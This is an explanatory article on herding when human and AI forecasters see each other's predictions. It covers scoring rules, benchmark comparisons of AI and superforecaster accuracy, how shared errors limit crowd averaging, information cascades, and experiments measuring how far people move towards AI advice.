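# Herding when human and AI forecasters see each other's predictions

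## How do people and AI models come to see each other's forecasts?

People who forecast world events estimate how likely they are, such as a 30% chance that a ceasefire lasts the year or a 92% chance that a central bank cuts its interest rate. Governments, companies and charities use these forecasts to plan. Since the early 2020s, AI forecasters have made them too. These are language models that work alone or with search and other tools.

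Herding means moving one's forecast towards forecasts one has seen, so that the group's forecasts bunch together. People did this long before AI models made forecasts. Herding can make a group more accurate when the people who move had the worse forecasts, but it can also remove the independent information that makes a group worth consulting. AI changes the scale of herding because a single model can advise thousands of forecasters in a day. The model may also have looked up the human crowd's forecasts before answering.

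### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If it rains on a day with a 30% chance of rain, the forecast may still have been correct, so researchers average the scores of many forecasts. They most often use the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

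Good Judgment sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. According to its *Not So Fast* (2026), its superforecasters held at 100% on whether the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, while market prices stood in the low 90s. The *Financial Times* later ran an AI system on the same question, with controls to keep out later information, and the system's forecast dipped below 90%. The scores below assume 92% for the market and 88% for the AI.

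| Forecast of a cut | Brier score if the Fed cuts | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 92% | 0.0064 | 0.8464 |
| 88% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Fed cut. Certainty beat the market's figure by 0.0064, and would have lost to it by about 0.15 had the Fed held.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) and is smallest when *q* equals *p*. But the Brier score does not reward independent work, because anyone who copies a good crowd's forecasts gets the crowd's score.

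Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events she puts at 70% occur. If only 80 of every 100 events she puts at 95% occur, she is overconfident. Human crowds are fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

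### Where crowd forecasts come from

A crowd forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking their median or mean. The simplest way to get one is to poll people separately and take the middle answer. Tournaments also score forecasters and let them revise their forecasts. On Metaculus, a large forecasting site, participants post probabilities and update them as news arrives, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Later forecasters can therefore see roughly what earlier ones thought.

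Prediction markets show every participant the group's forecast, because nobody can trade without seeing the price. A contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. A trader profits only by disagreeing with the price and being right, which gives people with private information a reason to act on it. A forecaster who defers to a busy market is often relying on a good forecast. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, measured the accuracy of prices on the exchange Kalshi, where traders bet on the next day's high in various cities. Contracts cover narrow temperature bands, and their prices together form a probability distribution. After its first hour of trading, the market was already about 10% more accurate, by root-mean-square error, than the best single public forecast, the National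 Blend of Models. The market was more accurate in six of the seven American cities studied.

### Routes of exposure

People can get an AI forecast directly by typing a question into a chatbot or a specialised forecasting service. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. Alexander then asked a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted the question.

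People can also see AI forecasts without asking for them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, now publishes AI probabilities next to human ones. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows expert medians and Metaculus figures beside the probabilities and written reasoning of three AI companies' systems. Most of the AI forecasts date from June and July, the expert survey closed on 27 July, and the Metaculus snapshot is from 11 August. People who answer the next survey can read the AI systems' reasoning first.

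A person can also absorb an AI's view without seeing its probability. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen and so has a stake in the matter, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If a model picks which five articles a forecaster reads, it has influenced the forecast, but the record of the final number won't show it.

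The most direct way for an AI model to see human forecasts is in its prompt. ForecastBench, the main public benchmark of AI forecasting, takes some of its questions from prediction platforms and can include the platform's current probability with the question. ForecastBench calls this probability the freeze value, and some models do little more than repeat it.

A model with a search tool can look up market prices on its own. In the *Financial Times* test, the AI wrote when explaining its forecast for the Fed's April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". For September 2025, it listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change. Good Judgment thinks this reliance is why the system matched the market but did not beat it. That would be enough to explain the result, since a forecast based mainly on the market's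 number will be about as accurate as the market.

Training is the hardest route to trace. Language models' training text probably includes news stories that quote betting odds, archived forecasting questions, and essays by forecasters explaining their numbers. A model can then repeat an old crowd forecast without searching or being given a market price in its prompt. This matters most for long-range questions, where a forecast made three years ago can still concern an event that hasn't happened yet.

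Some organisers deliberately keep human and AI forecasters from seeing each other's predictions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the Spring 2026 round of a Metaculus contest between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters ("Pros"). Metaculus hid each side's forecasts from the other but let the Pros see and discuss their own. In open tournaments and on markets, however, AI systems take part alongside people, so a forecast that appears to come from a human crowd may already come partly from AI.

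### Why two forecasts agree

Alexander's post gives three similar answers on the common cold but does not report whether the human superforecaster had seen the AI figures. Such agreement can have several causes, which call for different responses.

Suppose a forecaster puts an event at 40%, sees an AI forecast of 70% and revises to 55%. She has moved half the distance from her first forecast to the AI's, and researchers call this fraction, here 0.5, the weight of advice. If the AI had evidence she lacked, or a better record on such questions, she has learned from the AI, and the revision should lower her expected error.

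Anchoring is staying too close to the first number seen, regardless of how good it is as evidence. A forecaster who sees a forecast of 70% before forming her own view might settle on 65%, even if the 70% came from a random number generator. This looks the same as learning from the number, but an experimenter can tell the two apart by varying the quality of the source, because only people who are learning move less towards a number from a bad source. A forecaster can also anchor on her own first guess and move too little towards good advice.

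Herding is a property of the group. If a thousand people's forecasts run from 20% to 60%, and each person moves halfway to an AI's forecast of 70%, the new forecasts run from 45% to 65%. Each person may have learned something, but the group has still herded. The range has halved, which looks like a thousand people converging on the evidence, but it narrowed only because they all moved toward the same AI forecast.

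Forecasts can also agree without any contact between the forecasters. In Crosier's weather data, the National Blend moved four times as far towards the Kalshi price between its postings as the price moved towards the Blend. The Blend combines the output of weather models and does not use betting markets, so it was not following the price. Both were approaching the same temperature, and the market got there sooner. Among human forecasters in a room, the same pattern would look like deference. Two forecasters who read the same news story can likewise agree, and be wrong together, without seeing each other's numbers.

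Hiding forecasts does not guarantee independence, which means that knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help you predict another's. The usual measure of how far a group falls short of independence is error correlation. It measures how closely two forecasters' errors rise and fall together across questions, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high value shows that the forecasters share errors. To learn whether seeing each other's forecasts caused this, researchers have to control, or at least record, who saw which forecast and when.

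### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

How far it is reasonable to move towards an AI forecast depends heavily on how good the forecast is, and the evidence on that changed a great deal within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, scores AI systems on "dataset" questions generated from sources such as economic and conflict statistics, and on "market" questions from forecasting platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of every model. The human lead on market questions remained wide in April 2026, when superforecasters had a Brier score of roughly 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

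Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (one-sided p = 0.41). For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a noisy comparison can miss a real gap, and the Institute notes how much the confidence intervals overlap.

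ForecastBench now reports results on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. In the October standings given by Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 for superforecasters and the best specialised systems, and about 0.138 for ordinary people. A member of the public who consults one of the best specialised systems therefore sees forecasts that are much better than the public's own, while those from an untuned model are about as good.

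Good Judgment disputes the word "parity". The human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little updating. The AI systems answer newer questions, so comparing the scores requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Institute concedes grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the dispute, but its objection about teamwork is serious because earlier randomised trials found that teams of forecasters beat individuals. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one survey respondent also observes that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Chance is a less likely explanation now that several developers' systems have reached the mark, though systems scored on the same questions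 can also get lucky together.

Metaculus compares bots with a team of current human forecasters, the Pros, who can talk to each other, rather than with the old baseline. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team scored −20.03, which means that the Pros had typically put about 22% more probability on the true outcome (61% where the bots had 50%, for example). By Spring 2026 the score was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26 per question between the ten best bots and ten Pros (two-sided p = 0.935), equivalent to the bots giving 69.8% where the Pros gave 70%. Good Judgment's reply to the Institute had cited Metaculus as showing a human lead "by a large margin" in every round,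 but the two 2026 rounds no longer fit that claim. Four of the ten Pros in the summer round still finished above every bot.

A new superforecaster round would settle part of the dispute. The Institute scheduled one for autumn 2026, but Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December. Superforecasters have good reason to treat the best AI systems as peers on short-range questions with clear answers, and most other people have reason to give those systems more weight than they would give a peer. The case is weaker for other kinds of questions. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, and the resolved ones tend to be short-range. Researchers who spoke to Alexander (2026) for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as "if this party wins, what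 happens to the economy?" Alexander also finds that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year.

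## When does seeing another forecast help a crowd, and when does it hurt?

Most people who consult one of the best AI forecasters would improve their own forecasts by moving towards its number. But if they all do so, the average of their forecasts can get worse. Averaging works because people's separate mistakes cancel, and people who move towards the same number share its mistakes. Whether the crowd's average improves depends on how independent its members were to begin with and whether the AI's mistakes differ from theirs.

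### What averaging can remove

Suppose N forecasters each have errors with variance s², and any two of them have an error correlation of r. It is simplest to measure errors in percentage points from the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give, so that bad luck doesn't count as a mistake. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of N terms of s², one for each person, and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. The mean is the sum divided by N, so its variance is that total divided by N²:

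s²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

If r is 0, this is s²/N, and 100 people have a tenth of one person's typical error. If r is 1, it is s², and averaging achieves nothing. Dividing s² by the formula gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many fully independent people would do as well as the crowd:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 100 people, an error correlation (r) of 0.2 gives an effective number of 4.8, and 0.6 gives 1.7. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 when r = 0.2.

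*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the correlation between human forecasters' errors, which would make even an enormous crowd worth no more than about 3 to 10 independent forecasters. The true cap may be higher, because part of the correlation researchers find when they measure errors against outcomes is shared bad luck. If a 10% event happens, everyone who sensibly gave it 10% misses in the same direction.

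### A hundred people and one AI

Suppose everyone now sees an AI forecast. If a person starts with error e, the AI has error a, and the weight of advice is w, the person's new error is (1 − w)e + wa. For example, suppose 100 people have independent errors of typically 20 points (root mean square), and the AI has a typical error of 10 points that is independent of theirs. Everyone moves halfway to the AI's forecast, so w is 0.5.

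Suppose 100 people each move their forecasts halfway toward an AI's forecast. Each person's typical error is 20 points, the AI's is 10, and all the errors are independent. The typical person's error falls from 20 points to √(0.25 × 20² + 0.25 × 10²), or 11.2, because the AI's error is half as large as a person's. But the error of the crowd's average rises from 20/√100, or 2 points, to √(0.25 × 2² + 0.25 × 10²), or 5.1, because the AI's error is five times as large as the crowd's. After the move, 25 of the 125 squared points in each person's error come from the AI, so any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, and the average of all 100 forecasts is only as accurate as the average of 4.8 forecasts with independent errors of the same size.

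The diversity prediction theorem explains the loss. A crowd's squared error always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts around the crowd's mean. Here the crowd's squared error rises from 400 − 396 = 4 to 125 − 99 = 26. Moving towards the AI reduced the members' average squared error by 275, but it reduced the variance of their forecasts by 297.

The move toward the AI's forecast that is best for one person is much too large for the crowd. A person minimizes her own error by moving 80% of the way, which brings it to 8.9 points. If all 100 people do that, the crowd's error is 8.0, but the crowd's error is lowest when everyone moves only about 4% of the way. In general, if the crowd's error is C, the AI's is A, and the two are independent, having everyone move a fraction w of the way reduces the crowd's error only when w is below 2C²/(C² + A²),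 which is about 8% in this example.

But the errors of a hundred people are rarely fully independent. Suppose that they also share an error of typically 10 points, perhaps because they all read the same sensational news coverage. The crowd's error is now √(10² + 2²), or 10.2 points, and adding more people cannot reduce it below 10. If the AI's 10-point error is independent of the shared one, moving halfway to the AI's forecast reduces the crowd's error to 7.1 points. If the AI makes exactly the same error as the people, perhaps because it relied on the same coverage, the crowd gains almost nothing.

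| Situation, with everyone moving halfway | Typical person's error | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| People's errors are independent, and so is the AI's | 20 → 11.2 | 2 → 5.1 |
| People share a 10-point error, and the AI's is independent | 22.4 → 12.2 | 10.2 → 7.1 |
| People share a 10-point error, and the AI makes it too | 22.4 → 14.1 | 10.2 → 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the spread of people's forecasts also halves, from 20 points to 10, but the crowd is about as wrong as before.

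With the numbers used here, an AI whose errors are independent of the crowd's helps any crowd equivalent to fewer than 12 independent people and hurts any larger one. If the range Spiro cites is roughly right, most real crowds are below that size. So for an ordinary crowd consulting an AI that is clearly better than its members, crowd size matters less than whether the AI makes the same mistakes as the crowd.

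### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster can also go wrong by treating agreement as confirmation. Odds make the arithmetic easy, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies them by a fixed factor. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds on whether a government will fall this year, then reads a report of a split in the coalition. The report alone justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. She then asks an AI, which also forecasts 70%.

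If the AI relied on different evidence of the same strength, she should multiply her odds by 7/3 again, which gives 49 to 9, or 84.5%. If it relied on the same report, she has already used that evidence and should stay at 70%. She sees the same two numbers either way. Moving to 84.5% when they share a report would double count the evidence and add (0.845 − 0.7)², or 0.021, to her expected Brier score. That is about the size of the gap between superforecasters and the best AI on ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026. If she made the same mistake with a third adviser who had read the report, she would move to 92.7%.

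Usually the evidence overlaps only in part. Suppose a human forecaster and an AI have read the same report, and each has also found one item the other lacks. If each of the three items alone would justify 60%, both forecast 69.2%, while someone with all three would forecast 77.1%. Multiplying the two forecasts' odds gives 83.5%, which is too high because it counts the shared report twice. Averaging the forecasts gives 69.2%, which is too low because it doesn't account for the extra item each side had. No formula can recover 77.1% from the two probabilities without some idea of how much evidence they share.

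### Information cascades

When people choose one after another, the group can fail to use most of its members' information even if each person reasons correctly. Two papers from 1992 showed how this happens: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

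In a simplified version of the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, people take turns answering a yes-or-no question. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. The first person follows her clue. The second person follows his too, because if it conflicts with her answer, the two clues balance and he breaks the tie by trusting his own. Suppose both say yes. The third person can infer that both had clues for yes, and her own clue cannot outweigh those two, so she says yes whatever it is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing about her clue from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he also says yes, as does everyone after him.

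This is an information cascade. If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. A pair is right together 49% of the time and wrong together 9% of the time, so a cascade is right with probability 49/58, or 84.5%. This matches the coalition example because the cascade depends on only two 70% clues, however long the queue grows. If 100 people had answered without seeing each other's answers, a majority vote would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. In Banerjee's model, there are many options and some people have no clue at all, but people still rationally ignore their own information to follow others.

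A full cascade can happen only when people choose among coarse options, such as yes or no. If they post probabilities instead, the third person posts 70% when her clue points to no and 92.7% when it points to yes, so the fourth person can work out what she knew. That should make forecasting sites less prone to cascades than yes-or-no decisions. But it works only if later forecasters know how earlier ones reached their numbers. People who round, or who habitually move partway towards whatever forecasts they see, make it harder to infer what they knew.

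Suppose everyone asks the same AI before answering a yes-or-no question, and the AI is right 85% of the time while each person's own clue is right 70% of the time. Someone whose clue contradicts the AI should still think the AI has a 71% chance of being right, and so should follow it. From the first person on, then, everyone gives the AI's answer whatever their own clue, and the crowd is right 85% of the time regardless of its size.

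### What experiments on people found

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006 (198). The students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Depending on the question, they saw no one else's answers between rounds, the average of their group's last answers, or all of their group's answers so far.

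Students who saw other answers converged sharply, but their group's error hardly changed. They also became more confident than students who saw nothing, and the truth ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. With 12 answers, the side of the truth with fewer answers can have at most six. Seeing others' answers cut the number on that side by about one. A government that asked such a group for advice would hear from more confident people, but their answers would span a narrower range that was less likely to contain the truth.

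The word "undermine" in the title is stronger than the data support. By the diversity identity, if a group's spread shrinks and its error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. Lorenz and colleagues scored the groups on the logarithms of their guesses because the raw guesses were heavily skewed. The average guess for the murders was 838, while the logarithmic measure gave a far better group answer of 174. The students, however, saw the ordinary average, which pulled their guesses upwards. That happened to be towards the truth, and the groups' error fell slightly.

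Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, argued that the effect depends on who sees whose answers. They ran a larger experiment in which 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others. In another 13 groups, one central person saw the average of everyone else's answers, and everyone else saw only that person's answer. Control groups saw no one else's answers. Everyone answered three times.

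In the equal networks, the average member's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, measured in standard deviations of the first answers. The error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with decreases in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups, the error of the mean barely changed (0.69 to 0.68).

If everyone in an equal network gave their neighbours the same weight, the group would converge on its starting average, without this gain. Instead, people with larger errors changed their estimates more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours' estimates. More accurate people changed theirs less, so the group moved towards them. The tendency was modest (a partial correlation of 0.25), but groups that showed more of it improved more.

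The stars, by contrast, did not reliably improve over all the questions together. When the central person's answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the opposite side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Sorting the cases this way makes some such pattern almost inevitable, so the overall result is more informative. The central person can help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 120 is further off than the group but pulls it in the right direction.

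Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, includes a version of that experiment and a reanalysis of the Zurich data. The reanalysis confirmed that individual students had become more accurate, but Becker calculated that the study was too small to detect a change in the groups' accuracy. When Becker repeated the equal-network design with financial forecasts, individuals improved again but the group's mean did not. A small gain could have gone unnoticed, because financial outcomes are noisy and the groups were accurate to begin with. Even so, only the gain for individuals looks dependable.

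Researchers still disagree about how much the network explains. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) treats centralisation as the key network property for crowd wisdom. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq et al., 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 people in total and found that the network alone does not determine whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model, in which the effect of influence depends on the group's starting accuracy and diversity. Similarly, in the example of the hundred people, the same move towards an equally good AI hurts one crowd and helps another.

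### Hiding the consensus on a real forecasting site

The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Until late 2015, users could see everyone else's forecasts and the running average before giving their own, and the site logged who had looked. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. Users who had looked were more accurate by about 0.7 cents a share, but the average forecast became less accurate as more users looked. The paper estimates that the average would be 3.8 cents less accurate if every user had looked than if none had. The median error of the site's average was only 3 cents.

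People may look at others' forecasts more when they know less, so Da and Huang arranged an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within a day by another user who was free to look. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate than that of the paired forecasts in 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a plain sign test gives about 0.02, which is still respectable evidence but considerably weaker. The blind users could also still see Wall Street's average forecast, so the experiment compares more sharing with less and provides little evidence about full independence.

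In the pilot for 13 companies, the blind users could revise their forecasts after seeing the others. Their average was more accurate before revision for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The differences were often tiny, such as a hundredth of a cent for Apple. When the published figures are added up, revising worsened the average by 3.2 cents across the ten companies and improved it by the same amount across the two, nearly all of it on Gilead, so it did not make the average worse in total.

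Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other forecasts from all users until they had submitted their own. In the following year, its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the change. Other things about the site may also have changed, but the improvement is consistent with the experiment.

Da and Huang also found that Estimize users trusted their private information more than a perfectly rational forecaster would. They suggest that this overconfidence protected the average. That fits the gap between the 80% move that suits one person and the 4% move that suits the crowd, since forecasters who stick to their own views are less accurate individually but make the crowd more accurate.

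### One adviser for everyone

An AI that everyone consults is at the centre of a star network. If each person moves their forecast a share w of the way towards the AI's, the crowd's forecast keeps at least w times the AI's error however many people join, provided that their own errors are independent of the AI's. How far people move has to be measured by experiment. On a forecasting site, later users can see whose number they are following, but when ten people privately consult the same chatbot, their forecasts look like ten separate opinions.

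The AI's central position is easier to justify than that of the people in the star experiment. They were placed there by chance, and a person's accuracy on one question barely predicted their accuracy on the next (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04), whereas a good AI forecaster has a record over thousands of questions. But the central people could see the average of everyone else's answers, and their error fell from 0.98 to 0.78 as they revised. An AI that gives every user the same answer without seeing the crowd's forecast can't correct itself this way.

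Prominent forecasters are not necessarily more accurate either. Da and Huang ranked Estimize users by how often others viewed them, using Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and found that the influential users were no more accurate than the rest. The site's average still followed them. When they were more optimistic than the average while the company's share price was falling, the final average became less accurate because later users repeated the error instead of offsetting it.

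Self-interest may lead people to rely on the same adviser even when this hurts the group. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, although both would do better if neither used it.

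The proof depends on what happens to the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas a fresh ranking might have found someone better. If the algorithm is just accurate enough to offset this disadvantage, a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own human evaluator. Two firms that both use the algorithm then do as well as a firm that keeps its own evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. But that firm would do better if its rival also used a human evaluator, who would more often leave the best candidate available. So both firms do better with human evaluators than with the shared algorithm, yet a slightly more accurate algorithm would lead both to switch to it.

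The theorem doesn't apply directly to forecasters, because they don't compete for a single candidate. But the conflict between what is best for each person and what is best for the group carries over. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), a follow-up on the hiring case, proves that when no firm can gain by switching its source of advice, the firms together still get at least half of the best achievable value. This holds for any number of firms, as long as each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

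Averaged forecasts have no such floor. In the example of the hundred people, the crowd's error rises from 2 points to 8 if everyone moves 80% of the way to the AI's forecast. With ten thousand people and independent errors of the same size, it would rise from 0.2 points to 8.

Using several AI models would help if they made different mistakes, but Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models still have some useful differences. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, a weighted combination of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest one. Adding more models to the pair did not consistently help.

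## How far do people move when shown an AI forecast?

The earlier example had a hundred people move halfway towards the AI's forecast to keep the arithmetic easy. Real people might barely move, or they might adopt the AI's number outright. Since late 2023, researchers have run a handful of experiments in which people forecast with an AI's help. Most measured whether people became more accurate. Fewer directly measured how far people moved, and the most detailed measurement comes from only 69 people.

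### Weight of advice

Researchers calculate the weight of advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Suppose a city official expects 400 applications to a grant programme, sees an AI forecast of 600 and revises hers to 480. She has moved 80 of the 200 applications between her first forecast and the AI's, so her weight of advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. The ratio can become very large when the advice is close to the first forecast. If the AI forecast had been 402 and she had moved to 410 for an unrelated reason, her weight would be 5, so researchers often discard such cases or cap the ratio at 1.

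Whether a weight of 0.4 on the AI is too much or too little depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the forecaster. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a forecaster who weights each source by how precise she believes it to be. If her errors have variance s², the AI's have variance a², and the two are independent, her best weight on the AI is s² / (s² + a²). If her typical error is 20 points and the AI's is 10, that weight is 0.8, as in the earlier example.

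Shared errors can increase the weight she should give the AI's forecast. If her errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1, because her own forecast contains so little that the AI's lacks that mixing it in only adds noise. If the AI is exactly as accurate as she is, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1. A superforecaster is in roughly this position when consulting one of the best systems on short-range questions.

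### Distrust and trust of algorithms

In experiments with human advisers, people usually move only part of the way toward the advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Before language models, it was unclear whether people would discount a machine's advice more than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they would have done better to keep using it, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. In 2018 they found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

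People may welcome an algorithm's advice until they watch it fail, so attraction and aversion to algorithms can both exist. This is a problem for forecasting, because even a perfectly calibrated source often appears to fail.

Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or with another person. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but those who talked to it donated no more or less than those who talked to a person or to nobody. A donation is a decision about values, so this is weak evidence about how much weight people give a probability, but it is a reason not to infer that weight from a survey.

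### Sixty-nine city managers

Liu and Sinchaisri measured the weights in a game that students played online as a university course assignment. Each of the 69 participants acted as a city manager for 32 rounds. In a typical round, they read a card about a municipal task, such as predicting applications to a grant programme from the record of earlier ones. They gave a first forecast, saw advice and gave a final forecast. Labels attributed the advice to the city's own "enterprise AI", to an outside "personal AI" or to a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, so nobody consulted a live model.

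When only one source appeared, the fitted weight was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. The 95% intervals are wide (for example, 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI) and overlap heavily. Each source also came with its own tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks could explain a difference between sources. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that people follow an AI more or less than a human expert.

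Averaging each person's weight of advice from the same data gives much lower figures than the fitted weights and reverses their order, with 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The fitted weights count each person in proportion to the square of their starting distance from the advice. Suppose one person starts 10 units from the advice and doesn't move, while another starts 30 units away and moves 24 units towards it. Their individual weights are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4, but the fitted weight is 0.72. The difference between the two sets of figures therefore suggests that people whose first forecasts were far from the advice moved a larger share of the way. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a similar pattern with human neighbours, where people with larger errors revised more.

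Either set of weights would considerably change the errors in the earlier example of a hundred independent people. If each person gave the AI forecast a weight of 0.4, the typical person's error would fall from 20 points to 12.6, but the error of their average would rise from 2 points to 4.2. At a weight of 0.65, the typical person's error would be 9.6 points and the error of their average would be 6.5.

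In the rounds that showed both AIs together, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. Under the precision model, someone who gives one AI 0.65 when it appears alone and the other 0.55, and who thinks the two AIs' errors are unrelated, should keep only about 0.25 on her own forecast when she sees both. Participants kept more, as they should have if they suspected that the AIs shared evidence. But the tasks differed and the estimates are loose, so the difference could easily be noise.

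Participants probably gave their own forecasts too much weight. In the later rounds, where Liu and Sinchaisri compared advice policies, people who saw ordinary advice from both AIs made final forecasts with an average error of 30.3. If they had ignored their own forecasts and averaged the two AI forecasts, the error would have been 25.0. In other rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's forecast so that the average of the two AI forecasts was exactly right, but participants still missed by 24.9.

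People also have to look at a forecast before it can influence them. For ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's number only by typing a code within a time limit. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many ran out of time. The same people tended to miss it each time. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it and three always did. In both four-character rounds, 28 people missed the advice, compared with about 17 expected if everyone had been equally likely to look and had decided afresh each time. If a forecasting site put its AI forecast behind even a small obstacle, a sizeable group of users might therefore never see it.

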